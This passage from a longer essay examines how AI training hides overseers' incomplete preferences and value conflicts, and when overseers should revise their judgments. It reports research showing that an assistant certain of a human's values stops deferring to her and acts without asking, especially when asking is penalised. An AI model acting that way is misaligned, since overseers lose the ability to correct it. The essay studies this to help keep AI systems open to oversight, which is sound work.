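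The participants' consistent choices don't show that they had no preference gaps. The survey required an answer to every question, so someone who broke every tie with the same habit could have passed the consistency test. Each person also saw each scenario only once per condition, so the study can't show whether they would give the same weights a month later. Guzmán and colleagues think the mind builds a ranking for the situation and then discards it. Consistent choices also don't rule out the kind of regret Williams described.

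### Whether several rankings fit better

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked whether one ranking with random errors could explain the choices of seven open-weight models. The models compared pairs of items from four sets of 50: jokes, US cities by population, isotopes by half-life, and people whom a driverless car might have to sacrifice, taken from an online experiment called the Moral Machine. The researchers presented every pair in four wordings and in both orders.

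If a model has a single ranking and its errors are independent, its choices should obey a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If X beats Y at least half the time, and Y beats Z at least half the time, X should beat Z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The results in the A-plus table break this rule. A-plus beats A 95% of the time and A beats B half the time, so A-plus should beat B at least 95% of the time, but it beats B only half the time. GPT-OSS-20B broke the rule more severely, because its choices formed a cycle. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

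A single ranking failed in nearly every case. The violations remained when Chawla and colleagues looked at one wording and one order at a time, so neither can be the whole explanation. They then fitted a model with up to five rankings. Each ranking *k* gives every item a score *s*, and each choice uses ranking *k* with probability π*ₖ*. Leaving out an allowance for purely random picks, the chance of choosing X over Y is:

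P(X over Y) = π₁P₁(X over Y) + π₂P₂(X over Y) + …

where P*ₖ*(X over Y) = e^*s*(X) / (e^*s*(X) + e^*s*(Y)), using the scores from ranking *k*.

Adding rankings never worsens the fit to known answers, so the fair test is to predict answers left out of the fitting. Chawla and colleagues held back a fifth of the pairs at a time. In most cases, the mixture predicted the answers on those pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and on half-lives.

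A model's answers can take several rankings to describe even when the question isn't about values. Isotopes have only one correct order by half-life, yet describing Qwen 2.5 14B's answers about them took the equivalent of about 4.5 rankings. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, though Denver is the 19th-largest city in the United States. The model has conflicting beliefs about Denver's population, or several ways of guessing it, rather than several values.

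Chawla and colleagues attribute the extra rankings to confusion on the factual tasks and to several systems of value on the moral ones. They may be right, but the fit is the same kind of evidence in both cases. They acknowledge that correlated errors could look like separate rankings, and that nothing independent of the choices has confirmed the rankings they found. They also say that the models only behave *as if* they had several rankings. In nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, the choices broke the rule but the mixture settled on roughly one ranking, so something other than several rankings may also cause violations.

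Fitting the human answers to the Moral Machine also took more than one ranking. One, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, protected doctors and executives. But these answers came from many people, and two groups who disagree would produce this pattern even if nobody in either group felt any conflict. The same problem arises when an overseer is a team, because two rankings fitted to its answers might belong to two reviewers, or to one reviewer who changed their mind.

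Supplying the missing facts would help to separate confusion from conflict. If DeepSeek-R1 were given the census figures, its extra rankings of cities should disappear. If a model kept its extra rankings of whom to sacrifice even when given every relevant fact, and when the wording and order changed, ignorance would be a much less likely explanation. One can also ask a single overseer for reasons. If it cites candour whenever it picks A and kindness whenever it picks B, and does the same with drafts it has never seen, that is better evidence of two lasting values than any fit to its past choices.

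## How AI training hides an overseer's conflict, and how to keep it visible

An overseer's reasons seldom reach the training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a scoring function, called a reward model, on people's judgments. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that people usually have to choose one of two answers and can't call them incomparable. For the letters to the patient, the data would show how often the overseer picked A over B, but not that it cited candour one time and kindness the next.

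### From choices to scores

A reward model usually rests on a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(X over Y) = e^*r*(X) / (e^*r*(X) + e^*r*(Y))

Here P(X over Y) is the probability that the overseer picks draft X when the alternative is Y, *r*(X) and *r*(Y) are the scores of the two drafts, and *e* is a constant, about 2.718. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal and 90% if X is 2.2 points ahead. Training starts from rough scores and adjusts them until the overseer's recorded choices are as probable as possible.

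The formula is the two-option case of a general model of human choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes this model as the most common one in work on AI alignment. The general version multiplies every score by a number, β, for how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and when β is large, the person almost always picks the option with the highest score. Both versions give each option a single score and treat any inconsistency in the person's choices as noise.

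Suppose the form has no box for "neither". Forced to choose, the overseer splits evenly between A and B, and picks A-plus over A 90% of the time. Training records the gap in the overseer's preferences between A and B as indifference, so the reward model gives them equal scores and puts A-plus 2.2 points above both. It therefore predicts that A-plus will beat B 90% of the time, although the overseer would still split about evenly between them.

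Adding the missing comparison to the data doesn't fix this. The last column shows the best fit when the overseer has compared each pair equally often.

| Comparison | Overseer's choices | Model trained on the first two rows | Model trained on all three rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 50–50 | 50–50 | 36–64 |
| A-plus against A | 90–10 | 90–10 | 76–24 |
| A-plus against B | about 50–50 | 90–10 | 64–36 |

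The second model is wrong about every pair. It scores B slightly above A and A-plus slightly above B, though the overseer holds neither preference, and it understates the one clear preference in the data. More answers of the same kind would not help, because no three scores can reproduce the overseer's choices.

These errors affect what the system writes. A language model trained to raise its score under the first model would learn to favour A-plus over B every time. If the overseer had instead seen a polished version of B, the language model would have learned to favour that version over A. Whether it wrote a candid letter or a gentle one would then depend on which draft someone happened to improve.

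### When conflict looks like carelessness

Forced choices can also make the overseer look unreliable. Benavoli and colleagues imagine a person who has two measures of value and, when made to choose, combines them using a weight that varies slightly between questions. Suppose the overseer's weight on candour averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so nearly all its weights fall between 0.3 and 0.7. At the average weight, B beats A by 6.5 to 6. By their formula, the overseer will still pick A about 29% of the time.

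The apparent noise varies by pair and equals 0.1 times the gap between the two options' difference in candour and their difference in kindness. A is 4 points ahead of B on candour and 5 behind on kindness, a gap of 9, so the noise is 0.9. A-plus is half a point ahead of A on both, so the noise is zero and the overseer will always choose A-plus, apart from ordinary slips. An analyst could find the conflict by checking where the inconsistency occurred, but a reward model with the same noise term for every pair will not capture it.

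Benavoli and colleagues then ask how this affects an AI assistant whose only goal is to satisfy the overseer's preferences, which it has to learn from her choices. The assistant can act at once, do nothing, or propose an action and let her either allow it or switch the assistant off. Suppose the overseer would otherwise send A, and the assistant, which is certain that A scores 6 and B scores 6.5, proposes B. If it defers, the overseer has a 29% chance of insisting on A, which lowers the average score to about 6.36. The assistant therefore sends B without asking, having treated her concern for candour as a tendency to make mistakes.

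They prove in general that deferring is never the best option if the human's choices look noisy and the assistant has no uncertainty about her values. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the assistant learned from 30 noisy comparisons. The version that kept only one best estimate of her values, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred.

One remedy is to let people answer that two options are incomparable and to have the assistant learn several value functions instead of one. If the human is rational, deferring to them is then never dominated, meaning that neither acting at once nor doing nothing is clearly better.

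The title of their paper claims more than they prove. The assistant may choose an option that isn't dominated, but it doesn't have to. Deference also depends heavily on uncertainty. In their results, an assistant that learns a single score but remains unsure of it will sometimes defer even to a noisy human. And if the human does choose carelessly, an assistant with no uncertainty has no reason to defer, even when it allows for incomparable options. The proofs support a narrower case for recording incomplete preferences, which is that otherwise the assistant can mistake a careful person for a careless one and stop deferring to them.

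### Why optimisers miss hard choices

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, presented in 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Wang argues that the problem starts before anyone fills in a form. An agent designed as an optimiser looks for the best option, but when two options are incomparable, there is no best one. Wang calls this the Identification Problem. Current methods for pursuing several objectives at once don't detect incomparable options.

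The first method is to add up the objectives using fixed weights. For example, a self-driving car's planner scores each possible path on safety, comfort, progress and energy use, then picks the path with the best weighted total. Engineers set the weights by trying them in test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights reflect a defensible view of how to distribute risk. Fixed weights guarantee completeness, meaning that every pair of paths has a ranking.

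The other method is to list the Pareto front, the options that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Wang's example is a study of how far donated livers should travel. Wider sharing gives the sickest patients a better chance of an organ wherever they live, but longer journeys can damage the liver. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies, discarded any that another policy beat on one objective without doing worse on the others, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

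The front keeps the objectives separate, but it doesn't distinguish a hard choice from an easy one. A draft that scored 9.1 for candour and 0 for kindness would be on the front because no other draft is as candid, yet A beats it at every weight in the overseer's range. The front also doesn't distinguish a gap from indifference. An overseer with a fixed weight of 5/9 on candour would consider A and B exactly equal, and both would still be on the front.

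Wang also considers measuring how evenly a system spreads its probabilities over the options. An even spread could come from a value conflict, but also from indifference or missing information. A separate difficulty is that a good language model will readily call a choice hard and explain why. Wang replies that the model is predicting how a decision-maker would talk, not weighing objectives of its own. Even if Wang is right, an overseer who only wants a warning could use an accurate prediction.

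Wang's ethicists are certain that several weightings are permissible, so they could not give a designer the single correct weighting that an optimiser needs. Further research wouldn't supply one either. Wang considers this the most important consequence of the Identification Problem. Training on people's choices doesn't avoid the problem, because a choice doesn't show whether the person preferred that option or just picked it.

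### A jury of reward models

Wang's proposed solution turns Hájek and Rabinowicz's jury into a piece of software. The agent contains several reward models that give slightly different weights to the objectives. It has a preference only when they all agree, and a disagreement marks the choice as hard. Here are five such models comparing the drafts:

| Weight on candour | A against B | A-plus against B | A-plus against A |
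|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | B | B | A-plus |
| 0.4 | B | B | A-plus |
| 0.5 | B | Equal | A-plus |
| 0.6 | A | A-plus | A-plus |
| 0.7 | A | A-plus | A-plus |

Like the overseer, the agent prefers A-plus to A and has no preference in the other two comparisons. A majority vote would have sent B instead of A and hidden the disagreement.

Wang offers this as a conceptual sketch, leaves its feasibility to engineers, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. It resembles existing methods that guard against uncertainty about the correct weights, but it doesn't require that correct weights exist.

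If developers trained all five models on the same forced choices, each would learn roughly the same average scores, and any disagreement between them would come from chance differences in training rather than from the overseer's values. For the disagreement to reflect those values, the overseer would have to score candour and kindness separately and state the range of weights it gives them, or the training data would have to allow unranked pairs.

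Benavoli and colleagues show that the second route can work in a toy case. They simulated a person with two value functions who could select both options when neither was better on both functions. From 100 such choices among 60 options, their method recovered how each function ordered the options. Letters to patients would be much harder, because the simulated person made no mistakes and each option was a single number. Still, the result suggests that software can learn to identify conflicts without someone listing every permissible weighting in advance.

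The second limitation, the Resolution Problem, is that an AI agent can identify a hard choice without being able to resolve it. For Wang, resolving it means reaching a preference by deliberating, which requires the agent to be able to revise its own objectives. Some systems already modify their reward functions, but they do so under procedures that people designed for human purposes. Wang concludes that no known technology lets an AI agent reconsider its ends as Sartre's student could.

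It's unclear whether anyone should want to solve this problem, and Wang leaves the question open. An agent that can rework its objectives may drift away from what people want and become harder to interpret, and people may want to decide some trade-offs themselves. But some choices come too fast for people to make and matter too much to be decided at random.

### Chang's fourth answer

Ruth Chang's workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025) builds on her view that two options can be on a par. Most software that makes choices has three acceptable outputs: take the first option, take the second, or toss a coin. Her Parity Framework adds a fourth, which is to report that the choice is hard and ask people to decide.

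In Chang's example, a hiring program finds two top candidates. Arun is very productive, while Bing is more creative and better in a team. The program reports that they are on a par, and the hiring committee meets. The committee can commit itself to productivity on the firm's behalf, in which case the program raises the importance of productivity just enough to put Arun ahead and applies the new standard to later candidates. Or the committee can choose Arun without taking a stand, which she calls drifting. The program then records that Arun got the job but continues to treat similar pairs as hard.

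This distinction is useful for training AI on human decisions, because ordinary preference data would record both outcomes as "Arun over Bing". Chang adds that the commitment has to be real. If the committee only pretends to commit, the program will rank later candidates whom the committee would still find hard to compare.

Even the smallest adjustment that settles a case may be large. If the overseer committed itself to candour by choosing A over B, it would have to discard every weight up to 5/9, nearly two-thirds of its range. Its choice about one patient's letter would then decide many later ones.

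Chang also wants programs to work with judgments of value, such as whether a candidate is a good colleague, rather than substitutes for them. She cites an Amazon recruitment program that looked for people who resembled successful past employees, most of them men, and learned to mark down CVs that mentioned women's clubs. Finally, she wants many small systems, each for situations where the same values matter, because what makes a good hire in a factory may not make one in a university.

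Wang criticises an earlier chapter in which Chang argued that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for human input. Wang objects that Chang doesn't say which kinds of AI she means or why machines need to recognise hard choices at all, given that people have long relied on ordinary software that can't. Wang also argues that waiting for a person defeats the purpose of systems that must act quickly, and denies that tossing a coin is always inappropriate. Chang defines hard choices in terms of reasons for action, but Wang thinks no current AI responds to reasons.

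The last criticism matters less for the 2025 draft, in which the program only has to detect a pattern among the candidates and the committee responds to the reasons. The criticism about speed is stronger. Chang accepts that her approach would be too slow for some uses, and concludes that AI is less suitable for fields full of hard choices. That is reasonable for hiring or foster care, but it gives little guidance to the designer of a car already on the road.

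### Written rules that pull apart

Developers can also write down the principles they want a model to follow, and have people or other models judge its answers against them. These principles can include both honesty and kindness. Constitutional AI works this way, but Wang points out that its developers still make the trade-offs during training, when they build a single reward model. A conflict that is visible in the written principles can therefore disappear from the reward model's scores.

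Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of how such documents handle conflict, in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that set the two values against each other, then two more versions in which the user strongly favoured one side. In one example, a user about to address a board of directors wants a paragraph promising that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

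After removing failures, Zhang and colleagues gave more than 410,000 requests to twelve models (five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI). Another model scored how far each answer favoured each of two values, from 0 for strong opposition to 6 for strong support. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores for whichever value divided the models more. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement.

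The researchers tested whether disagreement pointed to faults in the rules by using OpenAI's published specification, which they considered the only detailed one available at the time. Three models from different companies judged by majority vote whether the five OpenAI models' answers complied with it. An answer failed if the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Requests (1,000 in each sample) | At least one of the five answers failed | All five failed |
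|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column, the share of requests on which all five models failed, is more informative. Within the high-disagreement set, that share rose from 0.7% where the models disagreed least to 9.7% where they disagreed most. One might expect five very different answers to include an acceptable one, so if all five fail, the rules themselves may be at fault.

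Zhang and colleagues trace some of these failures to conflicting principles. The specification told models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid helping with harm. When a user asks for risky information that might serve honest research, refusing breaks the first principle and answering breaks the second. They call such cases "fundamental logical inconsistencies", but the principles are consistent by Ruth Barcan Marcus's test, which requires only that they can all be obeyed in some possible world. A model could always obey both in a world where nobody asked for information that was both useful and dangerous. The specification lacks guidance for cases in which the principles conflict.

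Looking only for disagreement between models can miss conflicts in their rules, because models may agree even when the rules conflict. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The refusals complied with the principle requiring factual accuracy, but they violated others that required models to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion and put no topic off limits.

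Any two of the judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. In one dispute, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied an accurate course on other topics. One judge accepted this answer, while another rejected it on the grounds that leaving out well-established science made the course inaccurate. Some of the apparent faults in the specification may therefore be faults in the judging, although Zhang and colleagues checked the disputes and attribute most of them to different readings of the rules.

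A developer could rank the rules so that the higher one always wins. Benavoli and colleagues recommend this for shutdown, where the instruction to stop would take absolute priority over any task. They suggest that a developer's general instructions could outrank a user's in the same way. But a ranking doesn't help when two rules share a level, and an absolute priority can have absurd results. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a strict rule against killing might stop a robot from driving out to fetch a coffee. Benavoli and colleagues think the shutdown rule is easier to rank because it is clear what the instruction means and what will follow from obeying it, but few conflicts between candour and kindness are that clear.

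### Labels, several scores and people

An overseer that wants its conflicts to survive training has a few options, and each has a price.

| Method | What it adds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A label for "neither is better" | Marks the pairs that the overseer won't rank | Longer questioning, and labels that people may misuse |
| Several reward models | Shows which weights favour which draft | More computing, and someone must justify the range of weights |
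| Referral to people | Lets someone with authority decide | Delay and staff time |

Wang doubts that labels would work on a large scale. Most people don't have the concept of incomparable options, and would confuse incomparability with indifference or with not knowing enough. Experts could make the distinction, but then a small group would be speaking for everyone. The objection is fair if people have to classify their own state of mind on the form. The small-improvement test is easier for them because they only have to compare drafts, but it takes three questions instead of one, repeated often enough to separate a pattern from chance.

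Labels are also of little use if the reward model can't represent them. If developers treat "neither" as a tie, A and B get equal scores again. If they discard the unranked pairs, the model will still score both drafts by generalising from other comparisons, and one will probably score higher for no reason the overseer would recognise. Developers therefore need something like Wang's jury to make use of the labels, and they need labels or separate marks to train the jury.

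With several reward models, the overseer has to decide how wide the range of weights should be. A narrow range will hide some real conflicts, while a wide one will flag so many pairs that people start ignoring them. More flags also take more time to review. If a hospital's system drafts 1,000 letters a day and flags a tenth of them, reviewing each flagged letter for ten minutes takes nearly 17 hours a day. Tripling the number of flags would raise that to 50 hours.

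An assistant that accounts for this downside will also refer fewer cases. Benavoli and colleagues show that when asking carries a penalty, an assistant certain of the human's values never asks, even if the human's choices are perfectly rational. An uncertain assistant asks only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty. They advise people who want to remain supervisors not to penalise the assistant for asking.

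When referral is too slow, Wang allows that the agent may pick at random, which is quick, takes few resources and is perhaps fairer. But a random pick doesn't reflect the agent's values, so it is harder to hold anyone accountable for the result. The hospital could at least log that the system found the drafts incomparable and picked one at random.

The system should also log what kind of decision its reviewers make about a flagged pair. A reviewer may send A because the letter has to go out that afternoon. If the system stores this as "A is better than B", the next round of training will turn it into a preference that nobody holds. Using Chang's distinction to record whether the reviewer committed to A or drifted into it would prevent this, and would take one extra question to the reviewer.

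## When an overseer should revise and when to leave a conflict open

Suppose the hospital keeps such a log and reads it after a year. It covers 100 men and 100 women who had the same illness and asked the same question. In every case the reviewers recorded that neither draft was better and picked one. They sent draft A, the candid one with the figures, to 70 of the men and 30 of the women. If the picks were unrelated to the patient's sex, a difference this large would occur less than once in a million times.

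Each letter is defensible on its own, because the reviewers' range of weights permits both drafts. But the reviewers also believe that men and women deserve the same honesty, and the log is hard to reconcile with that belief. They have to decide whether to change anything and, if so, what.

### The case for revising

The clash may have exposed a prejudice. Some reviewers may assume that women can't cope with figures, though they would reject the idea if anyone put it to them. A reviewer who found the log uncomfortable could use pluralism as an excuse for keeping the prejudice, by answering that candour and kindness are both basic values and that hard choices have no single right answer. That may be true of the choice between A and B, but it doesn't explain why reviewers should favour kindness mostly when the patient is a woman.

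Pluralists don't have to accept the excuse. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (Yaacov, 2025) outlines a system that weighs arguments from several moral theories, but uses a moral threshold to exclude impermissible arguments and positions. The system learns this threshold partly from cases where following a theory led to an indefensible result. The threshold would stop a reviewer who openly argued that women should know less, but it would do little about these reviewers, because nobody has made that argument. A better test for them is whether they apply the value they cite consistently. If kindness explains the gentle letters to frightened women, equally frightened men should be getting them too.

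There is a case for revising even if nobody is prejudiced. Reviewers who choose freely will send different letters to similar patients, and no patient can predict which one they will get. If a daughter asks why her mother's letter had no figures, the answer "either letter was permissible" gives her nothing to appeal against. A rule of giving figures to anyone who asks how long they have left would be wrong for some patients, but people could know about it in advance and challenge it.

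### The case for waiting

The log gives reason to suspect a problem, but the reviewers can't tell from it what the problem is. They may have been too gentle with the women or too blunt with the men. Or the patients may have differed in ways that aren't in the log, if more of the women had said they were scared. In the war study by Guzmán and colleagues, people changed how they weighed lives when the facts about consent changed, and they had good reason to. If the reviewers responded to the log by sending A to everyone, they might extend a mistake from half of their patients to all of them.

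A wrong revision also discards a sound judgment, which may be hard to recover because reviewers who have settled on A stop writing down the doubts that might have shown they were mistaken. Training spreads the error beyond the one patient harmed by a single misjudged letter, because a reward model trained on the revised verdicts will score thousands of letters that no reviewer reads.

### The preface paradox

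Someone who leaves a conflict open keeps a set of judgments while suspecting, or even knowing, that it contains a mistake. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, the logician David Makinson (1965) describes a familiar situation in which that seems reasonable. An author believes every statement in his new book. Readers found errors in his earlier books, so he also believes, and admits in the preface, that this one contains at least one error. He knows that his beliefs cannot all be true.

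Suppose the book makes 300 independent statements and each is 99% likely to be true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the author is right to expect an error. To be 95% sure that no error remained, he would have to cut the book to five statements.

In 1965, Makinson cautiously concluded that each of the author's beliefs was rational but the whole set was not, and that an author who wanted a rational set would have to change it. *The preface paradox dissolved* (*Theoria*, 1987) describes the puzzle as an apparent duty to give up what one has a right to keep. In *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes* (2012), Makinson was more willing to let the author keep every belief, because denying that the book contains errors would go against experience and cutting it until it was safe would leave very little. The author should keep rechecking his sources,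 but only while the effort is bearable. Makinson suggests tolerating a known inconsistency when removing it would be burdensome and when even the smallest group of beliefs that can't all be true is large. *Rational Belief in the Impossible* (1991), a doctoral dissertation, argues for the stricter view that a person can rationally believe an inconsistent set of statements, but not one they know to be inconsistent.

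An overseer with a long record of verdicts is in much the same position as the author. If past audits found mistakes in 1% of its verdicts, it should expect about three in the next 300, but it would be foolish to discard all 300. It should be careful about combining verdicts, though, because Makinson shows that doubts about separate beliefs can add up when someone joins the beliefs. Two verdicts that are each 99% likely to be right are at least 98% likely to both be right, but for fifty such verdicts the guaranteed minimum falls to 50%, so a general rule that depends on all fifty is much less secure than any one of them.

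The analogy fails when only two judgments clash. In any group of beliefs that can't all be true, the probabilities of error must add up to at least 1. The author can divide that total among 301 beliefs, counting the one in the preface, and still be very confident of each. With only two incompatible beliefs, at least one is no more likely to be true than false. Makinson's condition about size therefore counts against keeping both.

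The comparison with the preface paradox breaks down differently when the clash is between obligations. One of the author's statements in that paradox is false whether or not anybody finds it, but neither obligation in a genuine moral dilemma is a mistake, so there is no error to find. *The Epistemic and the Deontic Preface Paradox* (Lissia and Sprenger 2024) constructs a version of the puzzle for obligations. A therapist with an excellent record tells Laura, a perfectionist historian, to put one deliberate mistake in her new book. She has good reason to do so, since it would help her a lot and one error hardly matters in a long book. But every claim in the book is important, and she has good reason to report each one correctly. So she ought to include a mistake, but there is no particular claim she ought to get wrong.

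Lissia and Sprenger point out that Laura could be in this position even if she knew all the relevant facts. Their solution, much like Beirlaen's, lets her combine obligations only while the combination is permissible. She can conclude that she should make exactly one mistake, but the logic doesn't determine which claim to get wrong, so she'll have to pick. Ross might say that her duty to report each claim correctly is only *prima facie*, and that for one claim the therapy outweighs it. On either account, she won't discover through more research that she was wrong to think one of the claims important.

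### What a wrong revision costs

The reviewers can compare the expected losses from revising and waiting. Let *q* be the probability that a revision goes the wrong way, *L* the loss per decision if it does, and *c* the loss per decision from leaving the conflict open. If a correct revision causes no loss, the expected loss from revising is *qL* per decision, and waiting is better as long as *qL* is greater than *c*. With *L* = 1 and *c* = 0.1, the reviewers should revise once *q* falls below 0.1. If they know only that one of two judgments is wrong, *q* is 0.5, and the expected loss from revising is five times the loss from waiting.

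The number of decisions doesn't affect the choice between waiting and revising. Over 10,000 letters, the loss is 1,000 from waiting and 3,000 from revising with a *q* of 0.3, the same ratio as for a single letter. The scale of training therefore isn't in itself a reason to wait, because training also repeats the loss from an open conflict. But scale does make it worth finding out more. Suppose a study during the first 1,000 letters would reduce *q* to 0.05. The loss is then 100 while the study runs and 450 afterwards, or 550 in total instead of 1,000, so the study is worthwhile if it adds less than 450 to the loss.

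It also matters whether anyone would notice a wrong revision. If the reviewers revise now, with a *q* of 0.3, and would discover and undo a mistake after 1,000 letters, the expected cost is

0.3 × (1,000 × 1 + 9,000 × 0.1) = 570

which is well below the 1,000 for waiting. In fact, revising would be cheaper for any *q* up to about 0.53. A trial revision can therefore be sensible even when the reviewers are nearly as likely to be wrong as right. But they have to keep the old verdicts and go on comparing them with the new ones, or the mistake may never come to light.

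If the dilemma is genuine, no revision is right, so *q* is 1 and waiting is better whenever *L* is greater than *c*. Reviewers who are unsure whether it is genuine can give that a probability *g*. The chance of a wrong revision is then *g* + (1 − *g*)*q*, where *q* is now the chance of going wrong if there is a right answer. Delay may also do harm if the reviewers hold the letters while they argue. The last column of the table adds 0.15 per decision for this harm.

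| Probability that the dilemma is genuine | Revise if *q* is below (no delay) | Revise if *q* is below (with delay) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 10% | Never | 0.17 |
| 100% | Never | Never |

When delay does no harm, even a 10% chance that the dilemma is genuine rules out revising, partly because the calculation treats a wrong revision as equally bad whether or not the dilemma is genuine. In a genuine dilemma it may do less harm, since any choice would have failed one of the obligations. If the loss in that case were 0.3, then with a *g* of 10% and a *q* of 0.05, the expected loss from revising would be 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.075, which is less than the loss from waiting. The reviewers can also usually avoid the harm of delay by sending B today and leaving the question open.

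The estimates are the weak point here, because the reviewers have to judge *L* using the same values that are in conflict. They can partly address this by trying a range of estimates, as they did with the weight on candour. With a *q* of 0.05 and a *c* of 0.1, for example, revising is better for every *L* below 2. But they may also set *c* too low, since it falls mostly on the patients who never got their figures and not at all on the reviewers.

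### Agreeing on cases without agreeing on principles

Judges often disagree about fundamental principles, yet they have to decide many cases quickly and keep working together. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, argues that they manage this through "incompletely theorized agreements", in which they agree on the result and a fairly narrow explanation of it but set aside the deeper theory. For instance, people can agree to protect endangered species whether they believe they have obligations to nature, want stable ecosystems, or think an obscure species might yield a medicine. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, adds that people who disagree about an abstraction move to something more particular.

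People can also agree on a principle but disagree about cases, as when they all think murder is wrong but differ over abortion. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) argues that abstract agreements are crucial to making constitutions, and that agreements on particular doctrines and practices are crucial to living under them. A developer's instruction that a model should be honest and kind is an abstract agreement. The hospital's reviewers need an agreement on a particular practice. They could agree to put the figures on a separate page that the patient can choose whether to read, without ever settling how much candour matters.

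The suspected bias is a hard test for this approach. Suppose three reviewers agree to send B to Mrs Novak. One gives more weight to kindness, another thinks she sounded frightened, and the third assumes that women can't cope with figures. They all accept that a gentle letter would suit her, so the prejudice never comes up. Relying on past practice can hide bias in the same way. Sunstein quotes Justice Stephen Breyer on why the US Sentencing Commission followed past practice instead of working out a rational scheme. Breyer said the members couldn't have worked one out because there were good arguments in every direction. That is an understandable way to reach agreement, but if past sentences were biased, the new ones may be too.

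Still, Sunstein's approach works well for finding a remedy once someone has noticed the problem. He observes that people can agree the government may not discriminate by race without sharing a theory of equality. The reviewers can also agree that a patient's sex should never by itself decide how much she learns, whatever their reasons. He also recommends reasoning at the lowest level of abstraction that will decide the case. For a log like the hospital's, reviewers have to go at least one level higher, from the single letter to the pattern.

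### A procedure for classifying conflicts

Hughes and Nguyen (2026), in *The Hard Part Is ∆*, propose that AI systems handle value conflicts by an explicit procedure. Their main example is close to the hospital's, a choice between a blunt prognosis and a gentler account of the same facts. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Detect.** The system compares several possible answers. It flags a conflict if it is confident that a set gain on one value would require a set loss on another, and the tolerances get tighter as the stakes rise.
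2. **Classify.** The system checks whether better measurement would make the conflict disappear. If so, engineers fix the measurement. If the conflict persists, the system treats it as a conflict of values.
3. **Adjudicate.** Hard constraints exclude some answers, and expected choiceworthiness ranks the rest. If small changes in the weights would change the winner, the system treats the options as incommensurable and offers a limited choice or refers the case to someone else.
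4. **Disclose.** The system reports any material trade-off and the rule that decided it.
5. **Audit.** The system chooses the rule before it writes the answer, so that it can't make up a justification afterwards, and records the decision in fixed fields that outsiders can inspect.

Separating bad measurement from real conflict is the most useful part, because the two need different remedies. But Hughes and Nguyen report no results, and their test set is a handful of prompts that check whether a system follows the procedure, not whether its decisions are good. The adjudication step also has a flaw. They provisionally suggest Lockhart's rescaling, under which the theory with the higher credence always wins if there are only two answers. But in their own two-answer example, lowering one credence from 90% to 70% can reverse the choice, which is impossible under that rescaling.

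The procedure could easily miss the hospital's problem because it examines letters one at a time. Candour and kindness would conflict in each letter even with perfect measurement, so the system would classify each case as a conflict of values even if the kindness scores were biased. If a model had learned from the reviewers that figures are unkind to women, it would keep sending unequal letters, and every log entry would look correct. The system also defaults to treating a conflict as one of values when it is unsure how to classify it. That default is wrong for suspected bias, because it leads to weighing values when someone should be looking for a fault.

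Hughes and Nguyen do include a safeguard that could help. The system reruns a case with controlled changes and must choose the same rule each time. The hospital could change only "Mr" to "Mrs" in the file. It would need to compare the letters as well as the rules, because the same rule can produce a different letter if the kindness score has changed. The log's fixed fields would make it easy to count the results by sex, but someone would have to think of doing so.

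### Conditions that favour each course

Suppose the reviewers judge files in which someone has switched the patient's sex at random, and they still send figures mostly to the patients labelled as men. The test has isolated one influence that none of them would defend, so *q* is low. The same people keep bearing the burden of waiting, so *c* is high. This is about as strong a case for revising as an overseer is likely to get, and it is stronger still if the revision is narrow and the reviewers can undo it.

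Now suppose that switching the labels makes no difference, and that more of the women had asked for a gentle letter. That resolves the apparent clash with equal treatment, but the reviewers still don't know how much candour should weigh against kindness. They should leave that question open if both values still seem sound after they have checked the facts and repeated the comparison. They should also wait if they can't tell which judgment is wrong, or if their revised verdicts will go straight into training without anyone checking the results. Meanwhile, they need to record the drafts they reject, so that a series of choices doesn't leave them with a worse letter, and mark the unranked pairs as unranked in any training data.

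The hospital can also revise one thing and leave another open. It can remove the patient's sex from the files tomorrow but keep the full range of weights, drawing lots when the reviewers can't rank the drafts.
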